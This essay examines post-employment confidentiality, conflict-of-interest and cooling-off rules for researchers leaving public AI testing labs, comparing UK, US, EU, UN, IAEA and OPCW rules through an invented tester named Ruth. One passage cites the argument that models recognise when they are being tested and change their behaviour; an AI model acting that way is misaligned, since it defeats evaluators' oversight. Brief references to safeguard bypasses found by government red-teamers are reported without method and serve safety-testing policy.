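# Post-employment restrictions for staff who leave public AI safety labs

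## Why a public AI lab would restrict its staff's next job

Post-employment restrictions limit what people who leave a job may reveal, whom they may lobby and, in the strictest cases, which employers they may join. Governments have long imposed them on ministers, regulators and officials who award contracts. Public AI labs, which are government or international bodies that study or test advanced AI, are a newer case. Their researchers may work with an AI company's unreleased models, read its confidential documents and learn how its safeguards fail. AI companies are also major employers of people with these researchers' skills.

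The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office do similar work under very different legal frameworks. These differences affect what the labs' staff learn and how much a company can do to protect itself.

### What the labs can see

The British government announced its institute in November 2023. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (New York Times, 2026) put the institute's staff at roughly 100 and its government backing at £360 million. The institute has no regulatory power, and its pre-release access, meaning permission to test a model before the public can use it, depends on each company's goodwill. In September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute that access, the first time it had done so, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from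 UK safety testing body*. At about the same time, the institute was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the US Commerce Department, and began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Its name has since changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), though most documents about its testing predate the change. It also works by agreement with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some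 on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, so some of the people who learn a company's secrets this way are not CAISI employees.

The centre is small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a budget of $10 million a year (about one-eighth of its British counterpart's), a run of departures, no permanent leader and a halt to publishing research. The less a lab publishes, the more of what its departing staff know is non-public information, meaning anything they learned through the job that nobody has lawfully made public.

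The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Unlike the other two, it can compel access to models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to demand that the provider of a general-purpose model give it access through an interface, access to the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and any level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. The Commission dates its enforcement powers over the most advanced models to 2 August 2026, so there is little record yet of how it uses them.

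Whether a tester uses an interface or holds the weights makes a large difference to what can leave the building. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run it. A tester who works through an interface sends requests and reads the answers while the model stays on the company's computers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, call this black-box access. Their white-box access covers the weights, architecture, training data and development documents, and grey-box access lies between the two, with a limited view of the model's internals. (Their study, which Google supported, concerns testers outside government, but the vocabulary carries over.)

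Interface access can still come with much confidential material. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI lists what it gave the British institute for tests of its biological safeguards: unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, model variants with guardrails removed, internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes sharing details of safeguard architecture, vulnerabilities the company had already documented, and live scores from the classifiers that screen for misuse. Neither company mentions handing over weights. The New York Times reported that the British researchers also receive no information about how the leading models are trained, so they don't learn what may be the most valuable commercial secrets.

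Apollo Research argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, so tests of inputs and outputs alone are becoming less useful for detecting deception. If public labs accept this argument and get white-box access, their staff will leave knowing more than departing staff do now.

### Three harms and the rule that fits each

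Companies have most reason to fear that a tester will take their secrets to a competitor. Engineers often move between AI companies, and each takes one employer's secrets along. But a public lab examines several rivals, so someone who leaves CAISI for one of the five companies it has agreements with may know about unreleased capabilities and unrepaired weaknesses at the other four. A confidentiality duty, which is an obligation not to disclose or use non-public information, addresses this risk. It can continue after the job ends, while leaving the person free to take any other job.

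EU law already has a rule aimed at this harm, though it covers a different group. When the Commission moves towards fining a model provider, the provider's outside lawyers and technical experts may read the unredacted case file. The July 2026 regulation does not forbid these advisers from later working for that provider or another firm in the same markets. But if they take such a job during the investigation or within three years of its end, they must promptly inform the Commission and give an assurance that they no longer have access to the confidential documents. For the independent experts who test models on the Commission's behalf, and who may have had access to the weights, the regulation requires confidentiality and a check on their ties to providers over at least the previous 12 months. Its article on those experts contains no matching duty to report a later job.

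A second harm occurs while the researcher still works at the lab. A tester who hopes for a job offer from a company might, even unconsciously, describe a flaw more gently or let a disputed result go. The money at stake is large. The New York Times reports that most staff at the British institute can earn no more than £145,000 a year, and that many have turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to work there. City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll* says the prospect of technology jobs may also affect British politicians' decisions while they are in office, but concedes that the effect is hard to measure.

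A conflict-of-interest rule can address this. A confidentiality duty cannot, because a softened report discloses no secret. A conflict of interest is a private interest, such as a job offer or a shareholding, that could sway official work. The rule requires staff to declare the interest and then give up either the interest or the work. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs the British institute, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. A researcher in talks with a company cannot sell the prospect of a job, so the usual remedy is recusal, which means removing the researcher from work on that company.

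The third harm is influence over former colleagues. A person who has left for a company still knows who decides what at the lab, which arguments succeed there and whom to call, and officials there may find it awkward to be strict with a friend. A cooling-off period, a fixed time after leaving during which some contacts, tasks or jobs are off limits, is meant to limit this influence. The concern is greatest for senior figures. Matt Clifford built the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute and later gave up the chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, over a job at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* presents knowledge of how Whitehall makes decisions as part of what such a company wants in a hire. It also reports that nobody has alleged any impropriety, and that both ARIA and Anthropic say his roles stayed separate.

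A cooling-off period can address more than one of these harms. If it is long enough, it also lets secrets go out of date and makes a job offer less valuable as a reward for a favorable report. But it is the only one of the three instruments that can keep people out of work they are qualified to do, so a lab that uses it where a confidentiality duty would be enough restricts its staff more than necessary.

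### Who moves, and how much anyone knows about it

People move between public AI labs and AI companies in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US lab, stepped down shortly after the change of administration in January 2025 and later led "beneficial deployments" at Anthropic, as Goldman (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic's technical staff, became the lab's director in April 2026 and lost the post within days. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. Goldman suggests that Anthropic's hiring of several former Biden officials, including Kelly, may have soured its relations with the Trump administration's technology team. A move can reduce trust in a company or a lab even if nobody has leaked anything.

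Beyond individual cases, the evidence is thin. The largest count comes from the Revolving Door Project, a US group that campaigns against corporate influence in the executive branch. Its report *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) found more than 100 former senior Biden staff at AI industry companies. The group openly regards these hires as a way for the companies to shore up political power. Its definition of the industry includes chip makers, lobby groups, venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI start-ups, and consultancies with AI clients. Because the group searched specifically for officials who had gone to such firms, its count shows that many took this route but not what share of departing officials did.

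A smaller study suggests otherwise. *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, published by Brookings in October 2026, found that for 27 former chief AI officers, the officials responsible for how federal agencies use AI, the post mostly reinforced the careers they already had. That is evidence, at least for this group, against the view that government service is a way into the AI industry. It is weaker evidence that there is nothing to regulate, because an existing career may be at a company that does business with the government. For example, Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026) reported in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* that Barbaccia, the US federal chief information officer, was going back to Palantir, a data-analysis firm. An official who expects to return to a former employer has as much of a conflict of interest to manage as one who is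 seeking a job at a new company.

Neither count covers the people who test models. The Revolving Door Project tracked senior officials from across the executive branch, and a chief AI officer's job does not involve probing unreleased models for weaknesses. Even Kelly and Clifford are better described as policy figures than testers. The distinction matters for designing rules because the two groups pose different risks. A departing policy official mainly takes contacts and a sense of how government makes decisions, which a ban on lobbying former colleagues addresses. A red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its flaws) may have no influential contacts in government but remember exactly how to get past a rival's safeguards, a risk that a lobbying ban would barely reduce.

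Irving has written publicly about both joining and leaving the British institute, where he became chief scientist. *Why I joined AISI* describes how he led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining. His farewell essay, *Reflections on AISI*, gives family reasons for leaving in 2026 and says that he will start a nonprofit research organisation while continuing to advise the institute. His is the best-documented technical departure, and it did not lead to an AI company, but a single case can't show how often departing staff join AI companies.

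### The case against restricting them

Public labs need people from industry, and restrictions make them harder to hire. The AI Security Institute advertises the senior OpenAI and Google DeepMind alumni on its staff as one of its strengths. Much of its recruitment relies on the idea of a "tour of duty", in which people work in government for a while and can then return to the private sector. Recruits who already accept a fraction of the market salary may turn down the job if a rule also restricts their return. The EU has a shortage too. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the AI Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A lab that writes a restriction can only guess how many candidates it would put off.

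Some of these moves can also benefit the public. Government testers have found flaws that the companies missed. CAISI showed how an attacker could take over computer sessions run by OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A bypass that government testers developed led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. Someone with that skill might do more good inside a company, where the work can start earlier. *Reflections on AISI* offers some indirect support. In it, Irving argues that safety work within AI companies keeps to a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and admits that he underrated independent research while he worked at one. People arriving from outside might widen that range, though Irving himself concluded that he should build another independent organisation.

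Testers who leave a public lab take developers' secrets with them as well as their own skills. A company that expects its testers to join a rival has a reason to show them less. Hurel and colleagues describe developers already restricting outside access because of security worries, which leaves evaluators without enough of the information they need. In Britain and the United States, a credible restriction may therefore help a lab keep the access that makes its jobs worth having. The Mythos 5.1 episode shows that access can be withheld, but not that fear of leaks is the reason. Anthropic had given no public explanation, and British officials suspected that American companies were turning protectionist. The argument differs in the EU, where a provider cannot refuse a lawful demand for its weights and so cannot protect itself by keeping testers out. That gives it a stronger claim that the Commission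 should control what those testers do with their knowledge afterwards.

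## Sorting what a departing researcher knows

Before a public lab restricts what a departing researcher does next, it needs a list of what that person has seen. A job title isn't enough, because two members of the same testing team may have worked on different companies' models, and perhaps only one of them had access to the weights. Without the list, a restriction has to cover every company the lab deals with, including those whose secrets the researcher never saw.

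METR, a US nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, is a useful comparison for public labs because it handles the same kinds of material and has published how it does so. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models during the same month.

### Seven classes of information

| What the researcher knows | Whose it is | Copying or memory | Who would gain from it | What ends its sensitivity |
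|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The company's | Copying | Rivals, hostile states and criminals, who could run the model | The company publishes the weights |
| Training methods and architecture | The company's | Both; the main ideas are easy to remember | Rival developers | Someone lawfully publishes the method, or better methods replace it |
| Unreleased capability results | Usually the company's by contract, even if the lab produced them | Memory for the main results, copying for the full records | Rivals and investors | Release of the tested version, or publication of the results |
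| Unrepaired weaknesses in safeguards | Usually the company's by contract, even if the lab found them | Memory | Anyone who wants to misuse the model | Repair in every version still in use |
| Hidden test questions | The lab's, or their outside author's | Both | Any company whose models the lab tests | The lab retires or publishes the test |
| Release dates and company plans | The company's | Memory | Rivals and investors | The company announces or carries out the plan |
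| General skill | The researcher's | Memory | Any employer | Nothing; it was never secret |

Disputes are most likely over who owns findings. The lab's staff do the work, often with public money, but the result describes a company's product. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Under these terms, the outputs of unreleased models and anything a tester creates or discovers by using those models are OpenAI's confidential information. A government body may have negotiated different terms, so a lab should check its own agreements before listing a finding as its own.

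The same excerpts exclude whatever the tester already knew, if the tester can demonstrate it. This is a reason to start the list on a researcher's first day. Someone who joins from an AI company already knows a lot about training and attacking models, and after three years neither the lab nor the researcher could easily prove where each idea came from.

The column on who would gain also helps a lab judge how much a researcher's next employer matters. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping safety information from the public: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Training details are most valuable to another developer, so the risk depends heavily on where the researcher goes. Many more people could do harm with a working method for defeating a safeguard, and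 a researcher could leak it from a university as easily as from a rival company.

### Why weights and findings need different controls

Nobody can memorise the many billions of numbers in a leading model's weights, so a researcher can take them only by copying files. The lab can guard against that while the researcher still works there. Hurel and colleagues recommend isolated computing environments that let a tester work with the weights but not export them, along with session logs and login credentials that expire automatically. If these controls fail, a restriction on the researcher's next job may come too late to help. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

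Labs also have to end access on time. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), an outside auditor's examination of its security controls, describes a checklist for departing employees and a three-day deadline for removing their access. Three days may be acceptable for ordinary documents but is a long time for model weights, and a lab could reasonably withdraw access to weights as soon as someone resigns.

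Closing a departing researcher's accounts doesn't erase what they remember. Some sensitive information is easy to remember, since a way past a safeguard may take one sentence to explain and a capability result may be a single number. Even a model's existence can be secret. The auditor's report lists the "performance, identity, or existence" of unreleased models among the data that METR treats as sensitive. No technical control can recover this knowledge, so a lab has to rely on the person's promise not to use it, on restrictions on their next job, or on events that make it harmless.

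The division between copying and memory is imperfect. A tester with white-box access will remember some of the model's architecture after the files are gone, and findings can also leave as files. Hurel and colleagues warn that enough of a model's outputs could be used to train an imitation, a technique called distillation, so a large archive of test transcripts needs some of the same protection as the weights. But Brundage and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside testers often get only interface access, so memory is likely to be the larger problem for most people leaving a testing job today.

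### When information stops being sensitive

A model's release does not necessarily free a departing researcher to discuss everything they learned from testing it. OpenAI's contract excerpts allow researchers to publish results from the version it made generally available, but expressly exclude results from versions it did not. If an early version behaved worse than the public one, the tester's knowledge of that behaviour stays confidential after the launch. In a security update from August, METR (2026) also puts data from models with their safeguards disabled in the same sensitive category as data from private models, even if the ordinary version is public.

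A lab can publish findings about a model before the model is released. According to The New York Times, the British institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, although Anthropic had not made it public. From then on, the institute's staff could discuss those findings, but not whatever else they had learned about the model.

Most of the evidence behind a published report can also stay secret. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". A researcher who worked on that assessment would be wrong to treat the whole subject as public. CAISI's halt to publishing, which ABC News reported,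 may keep some US findings secret indefinitely.

A weakness in a safeguard remains sensitive until it is fixed. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI help companies fix the flaws they find, so a lab can often find out when a flaw has been fixed, but a former employee may not be able to. Unless somebody at the lab has the job of telling them, they could stay silent for years about a flaw that the company fixed within a week, or assume too early that it had been fixed. A company may also fix the flaw in its newest model but not in an older one that is still in service.

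Hidden test questions are the one class of sensitive knowledge that a lab can usually make obsolete on its own. An AI company that knew the questions could train a model to answer them, and the lab would then misjudge what the model can do. If a researcher who wrote the questions leaves for such a company, the lab can write new questions, which takes time and money but doesn't restrict anyone's career.

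Training methods may never have an event that ends their sensitivity, since a company need never publish them. OpenAI's excerpts handle this with a time limit. The duty lapses two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they qualify. (A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.) A lab should not set the period by the sensitivity label alone. METR puts release dates in its most sensitive category, alongside architectures and training processes, but a release date loses nearly all its value on launch day, while an architecture may be worth hiding for years. The list therefore needs a separate entry for the event that would end each item's sensitivity.

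### Keeping the record during the job

A lab that starts this list in a researcher's final week will depend on what people remember. METR's February 2026 account of its confidentiality system shows how much of the list an organisation can compile during ordinary work.

The system has six levels, from public to "internally siloed", and staff mark the level on documents and chat channels. The strictest rules apply to unreleased models. Only researchers directly involved may know what such a model can do, when it will be evaluated and which company made it. They refer to the model by an animal codename, even in conversations where everyone knows what it means. Only the people evaluating a model can generate or see its outputs, and each evaluation has its own private copy of the code.

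Much of the rest concerns careless talk. New staff practise answering awkward questions in live mock sessions. METR warns them about meeting titles that appear on room displays, and about betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. It also warns them against confirming that METR does not have access to something, because a listener can work out by elimination what it does have access to. Staff keep a log of slips and near-misses and review what went wrong.

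The account is METR's own and describes the system only at a high level. It mentions the removal of access rights, but does not cover what former staff must keep secret, for how long, or where they may work. It is useful for post-employment rules mainly because it indirectly shows how separating projects can limit who needs a restriction. If only the people assigned to a codename can read that model's outputs, the list of those people is also a list of who needs a restriction when they leave. A researcher who never had access to a company's model can use the records to show this, and the lab then has no access-related reason to keep that researcher from working for the company's rivals.

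Such records have gaps, however, partly because access can widen during a project. When METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) began, only a small team could see the confidential material, but METR later shared information about the report with the rest of its core staff. An access list from the first week would have missed most of them. The reviewers also learned some things in calls and an interview with Anthropic employees, which a log of opened files would not show.

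Labels can be wrong too. The August security update describes a METR database that was meant only for data from non-sensitive models but accidentally received some sensitive data. Records may also not be kept long enough. The auditor's report gives one year as the minimum retention period for logs from METR's anti-malware tools. A lab that kept its access records for only a year could not use them to check what a departing researcher had seen in the first two years of a three-year job. In the EU, the Commission can have a provider's logs switched off, so the Commission's own records may be the only ones.

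A lab can fill some of these gaps by asking researchers to add to the list whenever they learn something important in conversation, and by reviewing it with them before they leave. The list will itself be secret, because an entry such as "unrepaired weakness, company B" reveals some of what it is meant to protect. METR had the same problem in its assessment of Anthropic, where it found that it could not clearly describe some redactions without revealing what they hid. A lab should use codenames in the list and should not give the full version to the researcher's next employer.

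### An invented example

Suppose a researcher called Ruth has spent three years at a public lab, where she tested unreleased models from two AI companies, A and B. She had access to the weights of A's model, and she found a weakness in a safeguard in B's model that B has not yet repaired. Company A has now offered her a job.

A's weights matter little for this move because A already has them, though they may look like the most alarming item on her list. The lab still needs to confirm that she has no copy, since one could reach someone else. If the offer had come from B, her memory of A's architecture would be one of the main concerns.

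The lab has more reason to worry about B's secrets if Ruth's offer is from A. Ruth knows how B's unreleased model performed, which A could use to plan its own products. That knowledge will become much less sensitive when B releases the version she tested or someone lawfully publishes the results. She also knows how to get past B's safeguard, and that knowledge remains dangerous until B fixes the safeguard, whatever job she takes. If she knows the lab's hidden test questions, the lab can replace them before it tests A's next model.

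Ruth's skill at finding weaknesses is her own, and is presumably why A wants her. But the method that worked on B's model might also work on A's, and A would have a good safety reason to ask her to try it. If the method was already public, or she knew it before she joined the lab, she can use it freely. Her position is less clear if she worked it out while probing B's model. Terms like OpenAI's make an exception for independent development, but only by people who had no access to the confidential information. Ruth could not rely on that exception, although a colleague at the lab who had never seen B's confidential information could rediscover the method and use it. She and the lab should agree before she leaves on which parts of the method she may use at A.

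## Writing a confidentiality duty that outlasts the job

Once Ruth resigns, the lab can no longer instruct or dismiss her, so protecting company B's secrets depends on a duty she accepted earlier that continues after she leaves. Most public bodies already have a staff secrecy rule, but they wrote it for officials in general, and small differences in wording decide how well it would work for someone who tests AI models. Some rules forbid only disclosure, and others may not apply to former staff at all.

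### Rules for international officials and inspectors

A public lab inside the United Nations system would start from the UN's staff regulations. Regulation 1.2(i) (United Nations, 2023) forbids staff to pass on anything they learned through their official position if they "know or ought to have known" that it is not public. Staff may still disclose such information in the normal course of their duties or with the Secretary-General's permission. The obligation continues after they leave. Because of the words "ought to have known", a former tester could not excuse a leak simply by saying he had assumed the results were public.

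The UN's rule on using information is weaker. Regulation 1.2(g) forbids staff to use knowledge from their official functions for their own gain or anyone else's, but does not explicitly extend the ban past the end of the job. Read literally, the two regulations would stop a former tester from telling a new employer a company's secrets, but not from applying them at work. The United Nations' *Standards of conduct for the international civil service* partly closes this gap by treating the "unauthorized use or distribution" of confidential information after leaving as taking improper advantage of the old job. But this provision uses "should" where the staff regulations use "shall", and the standards rely on each organisation to put them into its own rules. A UN lab would therefore need to write the ban on use into its staff rules. It should also work from the current text, since the United Nations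 (2024) reissued the regulations with editorial changes.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, covered more in a single paragraph. Regulation 1.06 of *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) forbids staff to disclose non-public information, to use it "to private advantage", or to publish anything based on it without the Director General's written approval. These obligations continue after the person leaves. The wording is half a century old, so it is a better guide to drafting than to the agency's present rules. The ban on publishing would be a heavy burden for AI researchers, who build their reputations on papers and could need a former employer's approval decades later. The agency's founding statute, reprinted in English in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), also forbids staff to disclose "any industrial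 secret". The UN regulation does not explicitly mention industry.

The closest match for an AI lab is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors see company secrets when they enter commercial chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids them to disclose confidential information to unauthorised people "even after termination of their functions". It also requires every staff member to sign an individual secrecy agreement. The OPCW's standard agreement (2015) covers the job and the five years after it.

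The annex does not explain how a ban with no end date fits with an agreement that expires. The most natural reading is that the general ban continues and only the personal agreement lapses, but a former inspector in the sixth year after leaving could reasonably believe that both had ended. A lab that copies this arrangement should state which duty survives. In 2020 the OPCW accused two former inspectors of breaching their confidentiality obligations. The provisions also forbid disclosing information but do not mention using it.

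Other parts of the annex reduce how much information needs protecting later. Inspectors may request only the information their mandate requires, and may not keep records of unrelated things they happen to see. Each post has a written description of the confidential information its holder may see. A country receives at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about activities on its territory. A public lab could give an AI company similar notice of who will test the company's model, which would also create a record of who the post-employment duty needs to cover.

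### Rules in the EU and Britain

Two provisions apply to AI Office staff after they leave. Article 17 of the EU Staff Regulations forbids officials to disclose information they received in the line of duty without permission, unless it is already public. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires officials to keep professional secrets "even after their duties have ceased", and specifically mentions information about companies. Article 78 of the AI Act extends confidentiality to outside experts by requiring everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, but it does not separately mention people who have left.

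Articles 17 and 339 cover disclosure, so, like the OPCW's rules, they are weak on how former staff use what they know. Article 16 of the Staff Regulations helps a little. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how EU agencies deal with ‘revolving door’ cases* (2026) describes it as a lifelong duty to behave with integrity and discretion, but that duty concerns which appointments and benefits a former official accepts. It doesn't specify which facts a tester should leave out of her work once she has lawfully taken a new job.

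The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and its civil servants come under the Civil Service Code. The code forbids them to disclose official information without authority, including after they leave, and forms part of their contractual relationship with their employer. The criminal law is much narrower. Several offences in the Official Secrets Act 1989 apply to anyone who "is or has been" a Crown servant, but they concern fields such as defence, international relations and crime, with stricter rules for the intelligence services. One of them might cover a method for getting weapons advice out of a model, but probably not a company's training recipe. The National Security Act 2023 criminalises disclosing trade secrets only where there is a link to a foreign power. If a British tester simply joined a company's rival, the company's main protection would be contract and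 the civil law of confidence.

### Whether US law reaches people who have left

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905, *Disclosure of confidential information generally*) is a criminal statute that protects secrets companies share with the US government. An offender can get up to a year in prison. The offence applies to a person who discloses a secret while "being an officer or employee of the United States". On an ordinary reading, that person must still have the job when they disclose it.

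The rest of the statute supports this reading. The punishment includes removal from office, which makes sense only for someone who still holds one. In 2002, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code, Congress added private-sector employees assigned to an agency under a federal exchange programme. It covered anyone who "is or was" on such an assignment, but did not use that wording for the government's own staff. An engineer who returns to a company after such an assignment can therefore still commit the offence, while a permanent colleague who resigns probably can't.

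Official guidance reads more broadly. The US Commerce Department's *2008 Post-Employment Rules* (2008) lists section 1905 among the authorities for a continuing ban on "using or disclosing" trade secrets and other protected information. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived page for prosecutors, requires proof that the defendant "was an officer or employee" but does not specify when. Neither document explains how the statute would reach someone who has resigned, and US courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. A lab should plan as if section 1905 covers only serving staff. Even for them, it forbids disclosure but not use. California's equivalent, section 1098 of the state's Government Code, covers both, but FindLaw's copy limits the offence to a "current" officer or employee.

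CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so the department's newer guidance matters more for its testers. The Department of Commerce's *Non-Senior Employee Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2026) applies to civilian staff with base pay below $197,220. It states that, even after leaving, they may not use non-public information, which includes companies' proprietary information, to benefit themselves or anyone else, "including your subsequent employer". This is the rule a lab would want, but the document is only a handout that summarises the law. It cites no statute for this rule, although it cites one for each of its bans on representing a new employer before the government. A lab that wants to enforce the rule needs a firmer basis, such as a signed agreement.

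General trade secret law applies to former staff because it applies to everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) describes two federal crimes. One covers theft of a secret related to a product in interstate or foreign commerce, by someone who knows the theft will injure the owner and benefit somebody else. The other covers theft intended to benefit a foreign power.

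The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added a civil claim, so a company can sue in federal court without waiting for a prosecutor. The claim also covers use as well as disclosure, so it fills both gaps in section 1905. But it would not let company B keep Ruth out of company A, because the Act forbids a court to block someone from taking a job. Any conditions the court puts on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows.

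Trade secret law also may not protect some of the lab's own information. The definition requires commercial value, which a training method clearly can have. Hidden test questions that a public body wrote and never intends to sell less clearly meet that requirement, as does a safeguard weakness whose main value is to criminals. An express confidentiality duty can cover both without anyone having to prove their commercial value.

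### Why use is harder to police than disclosure

Suppose Ruth has joined A, and a colleague in a planning meeting proposes a new way to train models to refuse dangerous requests. Ruth knows from B's confidential documents that B spent months on the same idea and abandoned it, so she suggests that the team work on something else. She has told nobody anything about B, so she has arguably kept a duty not to disclose, but B's confidential work has saved A months of its own.

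A disclosure has a recipient and often leaves a message or a file. Ruth's advice left neither, and A's next model will contain nothing that B could recognise as its own. Another engineer might have given the same advice after reading published papers, and Ruth may not be certain where her hunch came from.

Private employers nevertheless try to restrict the use of confidential information as well as its disclosure. According to the Federal Bar Association (2019), a typical confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to disclose trade secrets without prior written consent or to use them for anyone outside the company. The agreement should also make clear that the duty continues after the job ends. A public lab that relied on wording like that of Article 17 or the OPCW annex would ask less of its testers than an ordinary technology company asks of its engineers.

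But a ban on use can easily become too broad. The UN's regulation 1.2(g) bars staff from using "knowledge gained from their official functions" for private gain, even if the knowledge is not secret. Skill is a kind of knowledge and a salary is a private gain, so if a lab extended this wording past the end of the job, a former tester could break the rule by using testing skills learned at the lab in a new paid job. The IAEA's version avoids this problem by forbidding only the use of information that is not public.

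The new employer has its own reason to cooperate. The Sedona Conference's *Protecting Trade Secrets Throughout Employment Life Cycle* points out that when the old employer risks losing secrets, the new employer risks taking them in. A does not want B to sue it over something Ruth said in a meeting. The lab could therefore give her a short list of subjects she can't advise on, written without revealing any secrets, to show her new manager.

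If the list named the exact method that B abandoned, A would learn that the method mattered to B. Ruth would reveal nearly as much by leaving the room whenever someone mentioned it. A broader entry, such as "methods for training refusals", hides the secret better but keeps her from doing more of the legitimate work. If an entry is broad enough, it becomes a ban on certain tasks, and the lab should justify it as one.

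### Where a secret ends and general skill begins

US law protects a departing employee's general abilities. The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, archived guidance for prosecutors, says the definition of a trade secret excludes general knowledge, skill and abilities. Prosecutors must establish that a former employee took a particular secret, not just that the person came across secrets at work. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret*, a model jury instruction with commentary, similarly separates an employee's "personal skills, talents or abilities" from facts learned on the job, which count as trade secrets only if they meet the legal definition.

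The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive similarly preserves employees' freedom to use experience and skills "honestly acquired" in the normal course of their work. In England, the Court of Appeal held in *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986) that the implied duty of confidentiality that remains after a job ends protects trade secrets and similarly sensitive information, but not everything that was confidential during the job. That is another reason for a British lab to put the duty in writing.

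For Ruth, the line might fall as follows.

| Kind of work | What she may use at A | What she may not use or reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking safeguards | Published techniques, and her sense of which to try first | The sequence of requests that defeats B's unrepaired safeguard |
| Designing tests | How to write questions that a model cannot answer from memory | The lab's hidden questions |
| Reading results | The ability to tell a weak model from a faulty test | How B's unreleased model scored |
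| Advising on training | Whatever B and others have published | B's unpublished record of methods it tried and dropped |

Combinations are harder to classify because, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, a trade secret can consist entirely of public elements if someone has joined them in a unique and valuable way. A bypass that chains four published tricks might therefore qualify, even though Ruth could freely use each trick by itself. The department also warns that information a company regards as its "crown jewels" is often well known in its industry, so a lab should check B's label before accepting it.

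One useful test is how much the knowledge depends on B. If a technique works on most models, and a competent tester with no access to B could have found it from public material, it is close to general skill. If it works because of some detail in how B built its classifier, it is close to a secret. The test won't settle every case. Someone who has examined unreleased models from six companies develops an instinct for where models are weak. That instinct draws on confidential information from all six but contains no identifiable secret from any of them. No duty could stop the person from using it without ending their career as a tester, so a lab has to accept that they will take it with them.

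US law also expects the owner of a secret to take reasonable steps to protect it, which can include limiting access to people who need the information and having employees sign confidentiality agreements. A company can show a secret to outsiders for a limited purpose without losing protection, but it has to take precautions then too. When B opens its model to a public lab, the testers' confidentiality promises are therefore part of B's legal protection. If those promises ended on each tester's last day, B might find it harder to argue later that it had taken reasonable steps.

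### Choices for the drafter

A researcher should agree to the duty in writing before she gets access to anything. On her last day the lab has little to offer in return for a signature, and she may already have accepted a job that gives her a reason to refuse. Her departure is still a good time to remind her of the duty. The European Ombudsman found that the EU's securities markets and medicines agencies meet with departing staff to go over their obligations.

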